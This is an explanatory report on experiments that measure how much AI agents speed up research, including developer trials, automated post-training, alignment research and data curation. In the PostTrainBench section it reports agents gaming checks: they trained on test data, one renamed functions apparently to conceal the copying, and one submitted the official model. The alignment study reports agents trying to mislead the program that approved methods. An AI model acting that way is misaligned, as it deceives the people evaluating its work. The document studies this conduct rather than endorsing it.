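Almost nobody has measured how much more research people get done when their AI improves, yet the growth models depend heavily on this number. Experiments can help because the experimenters fix the task, budget and scoring before anyone knows the result. The experiments so far range from fixing software, which a program can check, to answering an open research question, which only an expert can judge.

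### Developers with and without AI

METR ran the best-known early trial in the first half of 2025, and Second Thoughts' *Not So Fast* (2025) describes its design. Sixteen experienced developers of major open-source projects picked 246 tasks, each an hour or two long, from their own to-do lists. They forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. METR then randomly assigned each task to either allow or forbid AI tools. The developers made their forecasts before they knew the assignment, so a habit of underestimating would affect both groups of tasks equally.

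Relative to those forecasts, tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%. The developers believed AI had made them 20% more productive.

Second Thoughts goes through the obvious objections. The developers used AI tools in 84% of the screen-recorded tasks where METR allowed them. They did not visibly improve with practice during the trial. Some may have overused AI. Those who said they were experimenting with it or using it as much as possible lost more time than those who said they used it as usual, but even the second group saved no time.

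The trial is out of date as a measure of AI, since the developers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. It still shows that skilled people can be wrong even about whether AI speeds them up or slows them down, which is a problem for any company that relies on its employees' own estimates of how much AI helps them.

METR (2026) started a second trial in August 2025 with more developers and newer tools. Developers who returned from the first trial took about 18% less time with AI, and new recruits about 4% less. Both confidence intervals include zero. TFD (2026) reanalysed the data in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* and estimated a 6% speed-up overall. The speed-up was 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially, and 25% for the developer who gained most.

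METR considers the data unreliable because more developers refused to take part, no longer wanting to work without AI, and some who did take part held back tasks that they expected AI to speed up. Suppose a developer has ten one-hour tasks, and AI would cut five of them to twelve minutes but not speed up the others. AI would save 40% of the total time. If the developer withholds the first five because half of them might be assigned to the group without AI, the trial measures no saving.

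Developers had also begun to run several agents at once. If three tasks would each take an hour by hand, and agents working in parallel finish them all in 90 minutes, the developer gets three hours' work done in that time even though each task took longer than it would have by hand.

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that recent models speed developers up materially, and that the true gain was probably larger than the raw data suggest. That seems right, but a figure that is too low by an unknown amount can't be used to calibrate a growth model. METR is changing its study design and looking at other methods, such as automated analysis of the records that coding agents leave.

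### Speeding up training code

A test with no human participants avoids these problems. Each time Anthropic releases a model, it gives Claude code that trains a small AI model, and has Claude make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 averaged a speed-up of about 3 times. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 times. Anthropic says a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to reach a speed-up of 4 times.

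Google's AlphaEvolve, a system that searches for better algorithms, also combines automatic scoring with many attempts. If gains of this kind carried over to a laboratory's trial runs, researchers could run more experiments on the same chips. This would ease the shortage of experiments that holds back a software loop in the growth models.

It is unclear how much of this gain would carry over to a company's biggest training runs, because the company has usually tuned that code already, which leaves much less to gain. A 52-fold gain is possible only if the starting code ran at 2% of the achievable speed or less. Anthropic's comparison with people is also limited, because it gives the time a person needs to reach a 4-fold gain, not the largest gain a person could achieve in a month. Anthropic also designed the test, ran it and reported the results for its own product. The rise from 3-fold to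 52-fold is still good evidence of fast improvement at this kind of work, since the task stayed the same.

### Post-training a model

Post-training turns a base model, which only continues text, into an assistant that answers questions, follows instructions and uses tools. In *PostTrainBench* (2026), Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues tested whether agents can do this alone. They gave each agent a small base model, a benchmark to improve it on, internet access and ten hours on one H100, a high-end AI chip. The agents got no starter code, data or suggested method. The rules forbade training on the test questions or submitting a different model. Another language model checked every run for cheating, and runs that failed the check received the base model's score.

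In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 had to train the model Gemma-3-4B to write short Python functions. It found a public dataset, wrote a filter to keep test questions out, and started training on about 203,000 examples. The training timed out after nearly six hours, 38% complete. The agent cut the data to 20,000 examples, finished a training run, added a missing file that had stopped the model from loading, and used the remaining time for a longer run. Gemma's score rose from 0% to 37.3%. The agent's use of Claude cost $4.62.

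*PostTrainBench* tests how well AI agents can post-train four base models, scoring the results on seven benchmarks. In March 2026, the best agent was Claude Opus 4.6, which averaged 23.2%, compared with 7.5% for the untrained models and 51.1% for the official versions post-trained by their developers. The later conference version of the paper reports 27.9% for the best agent.

Much of the early gain is easy to get. Base models often fail because they answer in the wrong format, and a few worked examples in the prompt raise their average from 7.5% to 18.1% without any training. Rank and colleagues expected agents to reach about 30% just by teaching models to follow instructions and format their answers. They thought improving from there to the official models' scores would be much harder.

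*TrainExplorer* (2026) reports November 2026 results for a newer agent, GPT-5.6 Sol, on one of the four base models, Qwen3-4B. The agent averaged 36.5%, compared with 4.5% for the untrained model and 44.8% for the official one, so it closed 79% of the gap between them. In March, Opus 4.6 closed 36% of the gap across all four base models. The two figures are only roughly comparable, because Qwen3-4B may be easier than the average of the four.

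| Benchmark (score in %) | Official model | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 26.7 | 15.0 | 16.7 |
| School arithmetic | 82.2 | 75.0 | 51.5 |
| Graduate-level science | 33.3 | 30.5 | 27.7 |
| Python functions | 70.1 | 56.1 | 29.0 |
| Calling software tools | 84.0 | 93.5 | 47.0 |
| Creative writing | 49.2 | 13.6 | 37.2 |
| Health advice | 29.6 | 27.5 | 32.6 |
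| Weighted average | 44.8 | 36.5 | 30.8 |

The agents' task is easier than the official developers' in one respect, because an agent trains a separate specialist model for each benchmark, while the official scores all come from one general-purpose model. But the agents get only ten GPU-hours, while official post-training takes thousands.

The agents could use any training method, but according to Rank and colleagues, every agent relied mainly on supervised fine-tuning (training on examples of good answers) and spent its later attempts working on the data and settings. Only agents running Claude tried reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from rewards for correct answers, and they used it only as a second stage. Many agents also stopped early. Claude Sonnet 4.5 typically stopped after two or three of the ten hours it was allowed.

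In an audit of the newer agents, the judge flagged 23 cases of cheating. Opus 4.6, the highest scorer, accounted for 12 of them in 84 runs. It copied test problems into its training data and in one case renamed their functions, apparently to hide the copying. Kimi K2.5 repeatedly failed to train its model and submitted the official one instead. GPT-5.1 Codex Max noted early in one run that the rules forbade it to generate training data with OpenAI's models, but did so hours later, probably because the rule was no longer in the text it could see.

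This also casts some doubt on the paper's most striking success, in which GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained Gemma-3-4B to score 89% on calling software tools, compared with 67% for the official model. The same agent trained three of the four base models on that benchmark's test data, often because the file containing the test questions was labeled "train". The 89% presumably comes from a run that passed the check, but Rank and colleagues acknowledge that the check can miss things.

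*PostTrainBench* measures the model that a training run produces, so an agent can score well on it without getting better at training models. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) aims to improve the agent's own skill. It generates many post-training tasks and records agents attempting them. These records can then be used to train a model that is better at post-training. This comes closer to the strict definitions of recursive self-improvement, because the improver itself would change.

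### Research with a measurable target

Agents can also do some research well when a score tracks their progress. In April 2026, Anthropic published a project in which agents tried to make a weak model reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was how far the strong model's performance rose from the weak model's level (0%) toward the level it reaches when trained on correct answers (100%). Two human researchers reached about 23% in a week. The agents reached 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing. People had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

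*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) extended the approach to ten kinds of bad behaviour in models, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong) and obeying disguised harmful requests. For each behaviour, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, sharing a literature survey, a forum and a leaderboard. An agent would propose a training method, write it up as a short paper before seeing any results, train a small model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and send the model to a separate evaluator.

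The evaluator measured the fraction of the gap to a perfect score that a method closed on each of three to five benchmarks, then took the geometric mean. A method that closed 60% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third would score zero, whereas an ordinary average would give it 40%. This makes it hard to win by exploiting one benchmark. The evaluator also rejected methods that clearly damaged a model's knowledge or its ability to do mathematics or follow instructions.

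On all ten failures, the agents' top method beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods they selected for further testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times the size.

For comparison, 28 human researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety spent up to eight hours each on ideas for seven of the failures. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues caution that this isn't a direct comparison, because the human researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas. On three of the seven failures, every human idea either scored zero or failed the capability check, and researchers who had seen that result would surely have revised their idea.

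The agents' result is also the best of roughly 150 scored methods, so some of it is luck. If all 150 were equally good and their scores differed only by random measurement error, the top score would on average be more than two and a half standard deviations above the true value. Chen and colleagues therefore take the result to support a division of labour in which people build the benchmarks, agents find many promising methods, and people refine them.

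Chen and colleagues also started 30 runs from a human researcher's idea and let the agents choose their own direction in another 30. Surprisingly, both groups did about equally well. This is some of the best evidence that agents don't need people to set their direction, though people had already chosen the score the agents were trying to raise. Training also takes only half an hour, so an agent that starts with a poor idea finds out quickly.

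The study includes a small example of an AI improving its successor. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. This early version had received only part of its alignment training. After 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the model trained on Sonnet 5's data scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten failures. The released Opus 4.8 scored 72% after Anthropic's full process. Sonnet 5 could change only the data, and nobody tested whether the gains would survive further training on other tasks.

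The monitors found less cheating than in *PostTrainBench*, confirming it for 39 of 1,601 methods. In 26 of these, an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by chance. Other agents imitated the benchmark in their training data or tried to mislead the program that approved methods. None of the 39 methods became a reported result.

### Open research questions

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on research without a score. They obtained two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but were not yet public. They gave an agent each paper's central question without the answer, and the original authors reviewed its work as they would a conference submission. Kirgis and colleagues call this a shadow evaluation. The agent can't look up the findings, and the reviewers have spent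 months on the same question.

The first question was whether a language model's persona, meaning its stable habits of behaviour, can be split into traits that researchers control separately by changing the model's weights. The second was about TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data. The agent had to design an alarm that, without access to the correct answers, detects when new data have changed enough to make the predictions worse.

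Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question for six days, with $3,000 of API credit for its own model use and a separate GPU allowance. It could browse the web, start other agents to help, and send drafts to several AI reviewers. The original authors helped set the budgets at a level they thought sufficient. People stepped in three times, to fix a software bug, to extend the original five-day deadline by a day, and to ask for a more readable draft.

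The agents completed all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments, and repaired rented GPU machines that kept crashing. Both authors thought the initial hypotheses resembled their own early ideas, and one agent produced a minor result that interested its reviewer. Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had faked or hidden results. In the persona project, a late experiment overturned the paper's main claim, and the agent reported this.

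The agents went wrong when they tested their ideas. They tried the most ambitious hypothesis first, on a small or artificial dataset, and dropped it after a negative result. The persona agent had planned about 42 hours of exploration but chose a method after five. The TabPFN agent considered six approaches and rejected them all within 14 hours, with more than 100 hours left. It never returned to them, and instead wrote a paper arguing that the kind of alarm it had been asked to design doesn't exist.

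The agents' own AI reviewers never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of revision, and they raised many of the problems that the human reviewers later found. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. They gave too much weight to one unusually generous outside tool, and treated serious and small flaws as about equally important.

Both agents finished with more than half of their API credit unspent, even though they could check the balance at any time. One declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after another rejection. Kirgis and colleagues point to a similar problem on *PostTrainBench*, where, according to a leaderboard note, someone had to prompt GPT-5.5 to continue each time it stopped early.

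The authors rejected both papers. The persona paper scored 2 out of 6. Its reviewer, David Africa of the UK AI Security Institute, objected that the agent had picked the five traits by hand and measured them with a nearly circular method. The agent trained the model on text typical of a trait, then counted words typical of that trait in the output. He also found the prose so dense and heavily qualified that it was hard to tell what the agent had done.

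The TabPFN paper scored 1. Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto called its central argument "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy", because the agent had tried a few signals from inside the model and concluded from their failure that no such signal could work. The alarm it recommended instead largely repeated published methods, and its accuracy fell close to chance on real data. Both papers also exceeded the nine-page limit, so the conference would have rejected them without a review.

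Kirgis and colleagues repeated the TabPFN project with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own agent software, in case the first set-up had held Opus back. This agent had the opposite problem with its budget. It spent the $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on testing hypotheses, and had only a few hundred dollars left for writing the paper. It found a real dataset, but again its experiments were too small and it contributed nothing new.

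In a separate attempt to improve the research agents, the team gave Claude Fable 5 the records of earlier pilot runs and had it redesign the software around the agents. The model made much the same mistake as the agents had, drawing broad conclusions from a single example and rearranging rules without fixing the underlying problems.

### How much can two papers show?

Two rejections are weak evidence of how often agents would succeed. An agent that produced an acceptable paper half the time would still fail twice in a row a quarter of the time. At the usual 95% confidence level, two failures in two attempts rule out only success rates above about 78%. Before the experiment, twelve of the project's collaborators gave a median estimate of 30% for the chance of at least a weak acceptance, and at that rate two attempts would both fail about half the time.

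The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers, and might have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues, who also chose the questions, disclose that several of them are known to doubt that runaway self-improvement is near. The agents had to produce a paper even if they had nothing to report, which may have pushed the agents towards negative findings. Anthropic had limited Fable 5's abilities in AI research, so the experiment didn't test its strongest model.

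The records of what the agents did are better evidence than the two scores. The same mistakes appeared in both main runs, in two earlier pilots and in the rerun with another company's model. Readers can check the reviewers' judgments against the logs of the persona project, but Kirgis and colleagues have withheld the detailed TabPFN logs because the original paper is not yet public. Five runs on two questions are too few to establish how common these mistakes are across AI research, and newer models may make fewer of them.

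### Where the agents' autonomy ended

Claude Opus 4.8 powered both the agents that beat the human ideas in August and the agents whose papers the authors rejected. The two studies differ in too many ways to isolate the cause of their different results, but one notable difference is that a separate evaluator scored every method in the study by Chen and colleagues, so the agents could see which ones to drop. In the shadow evaluations, the agents had to work that out themselves.

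The experts found the agents' initial hypotheses reasonable, and starting from human ideas gave the alignment agents no advantage. The agents had more trouble deciding when to abandon a direction. They gave up promising hypotheses too quickly but never gave up failing projects. In both cases they seem to have misjudged the evidence, giving too much weight to a small negative result and too little to a long run of bad reviews.

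There is some evidence that this kind of judgement is improving. Anthropic took 129 moments from real research sessions in which a researcher had taken an unproductive detour, and asked various models what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, compared the answers. Opus 4.5 beat the human choice 51% of the time in November 2025, and Mythos Preview beat it 64% of the time in April 2026. Because Anthropic picked moments when the human had chosen badly, the trend is more informative than the percentages themselves. Choosing one good next step is also a much smaller task than deciding to discard four days of work.

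Bad judgement does the most harm when the result is hard to check. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that even if no agent is trying to deceive anyone, automated safety research could contain systematic errors that neither people nor agents notice, which would leave developers confident in an unsafe model. The two shadow papers were bad enough for experts to reject easily, but a more persuasive paper with the same flaws would be a bigger problem.

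How far this limits a self-improvement loop depends on how much of AI development resembles the shadow evaluations, and Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much of it does. Anthropic argues that most progress is incremental, with researchers scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If so, agents that can only improve a score could do a large share of the work, as long as people keep giving them scores worth improving.

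Good scores can also take a long time to obtain. Chen and colleagues expect that harder failures may appear only when a model works for days at a time. Their five agents tested about 150 methods in 48 hours because each method needed only half an hour of training. If each test took three days, the same search would take three months.

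## Experiments on automated data work

In the earlier example, the geneticist used the agent to prepare a study's data, while the AI company used the same agent to curate training data. Curation can also include selecting, rewriting or generating the material a later model learns from. Only curation feeds directly into the next model, but AI companies also run studies, since every trial run produces measurements that someone has to clean and interpret.

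### A small messy table

Suppose a clinic wants the average weight and resting pulse of the people in a study, and its file looks like this invented one.

| Row | Participant | Visit | Weight | Pulse (beats a minute) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 3 March | 70 kg | 62 |
| 2 | B | 3 March | 154 lb | 71 |
| 3 | B | 3 March | 154 lb | 71 |
| 4 | C | 4 March | 81 | |
| 5 | D | 4 March | 68 kg | 38 |
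| 6 | E | 5 March | 75 kg | 66 |

A program can convert 154 pounds to 69.9 kilograms, and anyone can check the conversion. The weight in row 4 is 81, with no unit. Kilograms is a safe guess if the participants are adults, since 81 pounds is only 37 kilograms, but the table doesn't show whether they are.

A program can immediately detect that rows 2 and 3 are identical. Deleting one is right if somebody entered the same reading twice. But if the nurses took two readings at every visit, row 3 is a real measurement and should be kept.

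The blank pulse in row 4 is also easy to find but hard to handle, because the right treatment depends on why it is missing. If the monitor's battery died, leaving participant C out of the average does little harm. If the nurses skipped the reading whenever a patient was distressed, the missing pulses are mostly high ones, and the average of the rest is too low.

The 38 in row 5 may be correct, since some endurance athletes have a resting pulse that low, but someone may also have typed 38 for 83. With the duplicate removed, the average pulse is 59.3 if the 38 is right, 66.3 if the analyst drops it, and 70.5 if it should be 83. The analyst can't determine from the table whether the 38 is right, but calling the clinic might help.

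Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning or Recalling?*, sort errors by the information needed to repair them. A locally reversible error, such as the pounds, contains everything needed to fix it. A constrained error, such as the missing unit, leaves a few possible corrections. An underdetermined error, such as the blank pulse, needs information from outside the table. The classification assumes the analyst already knows the value is wrong, which is in doubt for the 38.

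### How well agents handle study data

To measure this skill, experimenters have to know the right repair in advance. *RADAR* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) started from clean tables and 53 questions about them, then used programs to damage the tables in known ways. OpenAI's o4-mini, which could run code, answered every question correctly on the clean tables. It got 83% right when the tables contained implausible outliers, 79% with inconsistent formats, 51% with missing values and 41% with contradictions between columns, such as a taxi ride that ended before it began. The instructions had warned it about all of these faults.

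Models often applied a standard routine, such as dropping every row with a missing value, without working out what was wrong. This works better for some data problems than others. When using code, o4-mini was right 68% of the time when the correct repair was to drop a row, but 45% when it had to derive a value from other cells, such as calculating a missing body mass index from height and weight.

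Those models date from 2025. Newer ones do better on familiar tables, but Yang and colleagues found that familiarity can inflate the scores. One of their tables lists films, some with a three-year range instead of a release year. The middle year is correct in 88% of these cases. DeepSeek-V4-Pro picked the right year for 91% of the real films. When the team replaced the titles and people's names with invented ones but kept the year ranges, its accuracy fell to 18%, because it mostly picked the first year. The model had apparently relied on memorized information about the films without detecting the pattern.

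This matters for research because a new study consists largely of facts no model has seen. But the test was harsh, because the models saw only 20 rows at a time, the prompt didn't specify which year to prefer, and the team had switched off or limited the commercial models' reasoning. An agent that could explore the whole table with code might well have found the pattern.

Models can also damage correct data by relying on prior knowledge. In another test, the table credited well-known films to directors who hadn't made them, and the instructions told the models to go by the table. The commercial models still changed up to 40% of these entries to the real director. In a scientific study, such changes could erase a discovery that contradicts accepted knowledge.

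Ordinary checking programs remain useful. Fadlallah (2026), in *Agentic Data Cleaning Without a Clean Reference*, inserted errors into financial, clinical and radiation data. Fixed checks for gaps, duplicates and impossible ranges scored 0.56 on a measure that combines how many errors a method finds with how many of its alarms are correct. The best set-up with a language model scored 0.42. Under its conservative rules, it made no wrong changes, but only because it repaired nothing. The model was small and open-weight, and it saw only ten sample rows plus summaries, so the result is weak evidence about leading models, which can also write and run the same checks.

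A good enough model can prepare research data for analysis. *Agentic coding without the cloud* (2026) tested models on data from a study that follows the same people for years. The data prepared by the best model, Gemma 4 31B, gave exactly the same regression results as the reference data in all six comparisons. The scripts of the worst model, Ministral 3 14B, also ran without a warning and produced plausible tables, but they filled gaps in the wrong order. Only a cell-by-cell comparison with the correct data revealed the error, and a new study has no correct data to compare against.

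### Clean data, wrong question

Agents also fail when the data contain no errors. The data-analysis company TextQL built a simulated food-delivery business in New York, with 81 million orders and records in 235 tables. Tomitsuka, Raayatsanati and colleagues (2026) deliberately kept the tables consistent with one another. In *Argo-Bench*, they gave agents 210 tasks, such as forecasting costs or banning fraudulent accounts, and graded the consequences inside the simulation. Claude Opus 5.5, the best of 14 models, solved 34.8% of the tasks.

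In many of the failures, the method was sound but the agent had measured the wrong thing. One task asked how many location reports the couriers' app had sent each month. The app reports every half hour when a courier is idle, but the company keeps only one report an hour. Of 47 completed runs, 46 got every month wrong. GPT-6 Astra noticed the gap and wrote that its count didn't establish how many reports the app had sent, but still submitted the count.

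Another task was to decide where to cut $9.6 million from courier bonuses. GPT-6 Astra carefully estimated where the bonuses bought the fewest hours of work and cut there. But the company paid the bonuses to avoid higher surge pay at busy times, so the plan lost $86,281, while cutting bonuses equally everywhere would have saved about $400,000. When the prompt stated what the bonuses were for and mentioned that the company had randomly withheld some of them, the average score across all models rose from 18.5 to 61.7 out of 100.

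So a sentence or two from someone who knows the business mattered more than most differences between models. AI research has the same problem whenever a team uses a benchmark score as a stand-in for what it wants to know. The 34.8% figure doesn't measure the success rate in real companies, because each model had one attempt per task, the simulation reflects its designers' assumptions, and real company data are messier.

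### Choosing what the next model reads

Having a strong model read every page of a web-sized collection would cost too much, so developers have it score only a sample for quality, perhaps a few hundred thousand pages. A classifier, a much smaller and cheaper program, learns to predict those scores from the text and then scores the whole collection. The developers keep the pages that score above some threshold. To measure the gain, they train two small models that differ only in their data, one on the filtered text and one on the unfiltered.

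Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues built the best-known example, FineWeb-Edu, described in *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024). Meta's Llama 3 70B rated about 460,000 web pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. The team trained a classifier on those ratings and kept the pages it rated 3 or higher, which reduced the dataset from 15 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) to 1.3 trillion. Training a small model on the filtered text instead of the unfiltered text raised its score from 33% to 37% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and from 46% to 57% on ARC, a set of school science questions. Both tests resemble school exams, so selecting educational text probably improves scores on them more than on other tests.

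Better data can improve training efficiency as much as better algorithms. *AutoData* (Meng, Srikanth et al., 2026) reports that replacing FineWeb-Edu with ClimbMix, a later dataset from NVIDIA, cut the time needed to train a model to the level of GPT-2 by 27%. In the growth models, that is a 1.37-fold gain in algorithmic efficiency, or about three and a half months of progress if efficiency triples every year.

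People designed both collections. Meng and colleagues, most of whom work at the start-up Weco AI, had an agent try to improve on ClimbMix by selecting the best 2.6% of its 553 million documents. The agent could use measurements of each document, including its length, topic, repetitiveness and how easily a small language model could predict it. In each round, the agent wrote a selection program, the system trained a small model on a sample of the selected documents, and the agent revised its program after seeing the score. Each training run took about ten minutes, and a search lasted 200 rounds.

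The best program for predicting text took a third of its documents at random to keep the collection varied. It divided the remaining candidates into groups of three and picked one from each, using a quality score with random noise added. Predictability raised a document's score mainly if its vocabulary was also varied. Without that condition, the program would have favoured boilerplate, which is very predictable.

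The table shows the average number of bits that models of three sizes need to encode each byte of unseen text. A lower number means better prediction. The last row gives the results for the better of the agent's two final programs.

| How the documents were chosen | 125 million parameters | 897 million | 1.3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.9484 | 0.7346 | 0.7055 |
| Quality classifier | 0.9954 | 0.7766 | 0.7499 |
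| Optimised mix of topics | 0.9550 | 0.7401 | 0.7124 |
| Agent's program | 0.9475 | 0.7334 | 0.7064 |

Both the agent and random choice beat the methods that people had designed. The agent's gain over random choice was between 0.05% and 0.2% for models up to 897 million parameters, and it disappeared at 1.3 billion. Meng and colleagues found the smaller models' gains statistically significant, but they are tiny. On a set of 22 reasoning and knowledge tests, the agent's advantage wasn't significant at any model size.

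The comparison favours random choice because the unseen text also comes from ClimbMix, so a random sample resembles it more closely than any deliberate selection does. This may explain much of the classifier's poor result on that text, since it was only slightly behind random choice on the 22 tests. The simplest reading is that people had already removed most of the bad text from ClimbMix, which left little for a classifier or an agent to gain.

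### An agent with more room to improve

The gains are larger when the collection is less refined. In *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?*, Kang, Li and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to choose 10,000 of 665,000 examples for teaching a model to answer questions about images. Over ten rounds, an agent could inspect the examples, write a selection script, have the model trained and tested, and revise the script. It couldn't change the training method, and an automatic check rejected any selection that overlapped with the test questions.

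The model averaged 28.8 on eight benchmarks before this training and 37.1 after training on all 665,000 examples. The best of ten random selections reached 32.5, and the best published selection method designed for this kind of task reached 33.3. Selections by Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, averaged 33.7 over three sessions, which is 59% of the full improvement with 1.5% of the data. A random selection ten times as large did equally well.

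The agents ran the procedure reliably but tried few different ideas. In one session, Claude Code first balanced the image sources, then spent most of the remaining rounds adjusting the proportions. Giving it a list of strategies or summaries of research papers changed its written plans more than its actions.

Kang and colleagues then required the agent to choose a published method for every round, explain why it applied and adapt it. The share of rounds that tried a new kind of strategy rose from 27% to 67%. One session selected examples that the model found difficult but left out the most difficult, which were likely to be faulty. It scored 34.9, the best result in the study. Another session under the same requirement scored only 32.6, and the average was 34.0. Since each session's score is its best result on the benchmarks that guided the search, all the agents' scores are probably somewhat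 too high.

Results kept improving with more rounds, up to 50, the most the team tried. A developer who runs out of new data can therefore use computing power to get more from existing data. But like the alignment agents, these agents depended on quick tests and benchmarks that people had chosen.

In both studies, the agent was a large model choosing data for a much smaller one that couldn't have replaced it, so neither study tests whether the agent itself improves.

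### Synthetic data and the importance of checking

Curation can also mean creating data. In mathematics, a developer can have a model attempt millions of problems, keep the solutions that pass a check, and train the next model on those. In programming, the developer can keep the programs that pass tests. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* explains that this works because checking such an answer is easier than finding it. A model that solves a problem once in twenty attempts can supply a correct solution if it tries often enough, and training on such solutions can make the next model succeed more often. But selection alone can't supply a correct solution if the model never produces one.

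Mathematics and code also have unusually strict checkers, and strictness matters more as the problems get harder. A good set of tests might accept 99% of correct answers and 1% of wrong ones, while a language model judging research plans might accept 90% of good answers and 40% of bad ones. The table uses these invented rates to show what share of the accepted answers is wrong.

| Checker | Model is right 60% of the time | Model is right 5% of the time |
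|---|---|---|
| Strict | 0.7% | 16% |
| Loose | 23% | 89% |

Even the loose checker improves the data on problems that the model usually solves. On hard problems, though, most of the answers it accepts are wrong, because the model gives many more wrong answers. A self-improvement loop has to keep moving to harder problems, so a checker that was good enough for one generation may not be for the next.

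### Model collapse

Training on unchecked output can gradually destroy information. Suppose a program measures the heights of 100 people, fits a bell curve to them, draws 100 artificial heights from the curve, discards the original measurements and repeats the process with the artificial ones. On average, a sample varies slightly less around its own mean than the population does, so the variance (the square of the standard deviation) shrinks by an average of 1% a round. The very tall and the very short disappear first, and after 100 rounds only 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%, of the variance remains on average.

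*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) showed that language models also deteriorate when trained on text written by earlier models. The team trained a small model on Wikipedia text, had it write a new dataset, trained the next model on that, and repeated the process. Given a passage about medieval church architecture, the ninth-generation model continued it by listing jackrabbits with differently coloured tails. When the team kept 10% of the original text in every round, the models deteriorated only slightly.

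The experiment discarded most or all of the human-written data at each generation, which no developer has a reason to do. It therefore doesn't show that AI-written text on the web would ruin later models, though many people took it that way. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) found that models got worse with each generation when synthetic data replaced the old data, but didn't collapse when the original data and all the later synthetic data were kept.

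Their mathematical model shows why. If new data replace the old, every generation adds the same amount of error, so ten generations produce ten times the error of one. If the data accumulate, the second generation makes up half of the collection and adds a quarter as much error as the first, the third adds a ninth, and so on. The total error, 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … times that of the first generation, never exceeds 1.65 times, however many generations follow.

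A model can avoid collapse without improving, however. *Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2024) showed that even a small fixed share of synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows. The two findings are compatible, because an error that stays below a limit may also never fall to zero. Neither result covers data that have passed a good checker. Since companies keep their human-written text and can filter what their models write, collapse seems unlikely to stop self-improvement in mathematics or code, but fields without a good checker pose a harder problem.

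### Will a shortage of data slow the loop?

Tom Reed, a former researcher at the AI governance organisation GovAI, told Transformer that AI research includes skills people learn from experience, such as judging which experiments are worth running, coordinating dozens of projects or operating huge computing clusters. Much of that knowledge exists only in people's heads, and some of it depends on studies that nobody has run, so he argues that better learning methods can't extract it from existing data.

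Collecting the data would take time. Reed imagines that every employee of the chip manufacturer TSMC wears a camera and narrates their work. He expects that a developer would need months of recordings before it could start training on them, that its first attempt would fail, and that it would then need more time to learn how to use this kind of data.

Peter McIntyre already sees a shortage of experts. His company, Trajectory Labs, builds training environments, simulated workplaces where a model practises tasks and receives rewards. Some train models to resist prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads. Designing these tasks requires people who are very good at such attacks, and there are few to hire. McIntyre has a commercial interest in describing this expertise as scarce, since his company sells it, but he also knows first-hand what building these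 environments requires.

Tom Davidson of Forethought, the research organisation behind the three feedback loops described earlier, doubts that the shortage will last. He expects AI to learn most skills in digital environments and to need only a small amount of human data to confirm that the learning carries over. He also expects large gains in sample efficiency, meaning how much a system learns from each example. Human learning shows that such gains are possible, since a teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, with far less data than the self-driving car company Waymo needed. AI companies already spend billions of dollars a year on outside data, so anyone who finds a solution could sell it to them.

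Simulated environments work well when their designers know the rules of what they are simulating. Chess has complete rules, and AlphaZero mastered it in four hours by playing against itself. The simulated delivery company is closer to ordinary work, and its designers needed 34 public datasets and reports to build it. They still left out the contradictions common in real company records. An agent trained there could learn a lot about navigating 235 tables, but not which of two conflicting tables to trust. More computing power allows more practice in a simulation, but somebody has to measure the real world to find out what the simulation lacks.

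Better sample efficiency reduces the number of examples a system needs, but not the time each result takes. If a system needs 10,000 examples of a laboratory procedure and the laboratory produces 100 a week, collecting them takes almost two years. A system that learned 100 times as efficiently would need only 100 examples, which take a week. But if each example is a test of whether a material survives a year outdoors, the first results take a year however few examples the system needs. The comparison with the teenage driver leaves out the roughly sixteen years the driver has already spent learning to see, move and predict what other people will do.

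Deployment is another source of data, which grows with sales. When an agent edits a customer's program or spreadsheet, the company may be able to see whether the customer keeps the result, corrects it or starts again. This feedback reflects the messy, unstated requirements that simulations leave out. But customers also accept wrong results that look right. The silent errors in the long-running study would have counted as successes, because the scripts ran and the tables looked fine. Deployment also produces little data about work that nobody yet gives to AI, including most physical work.

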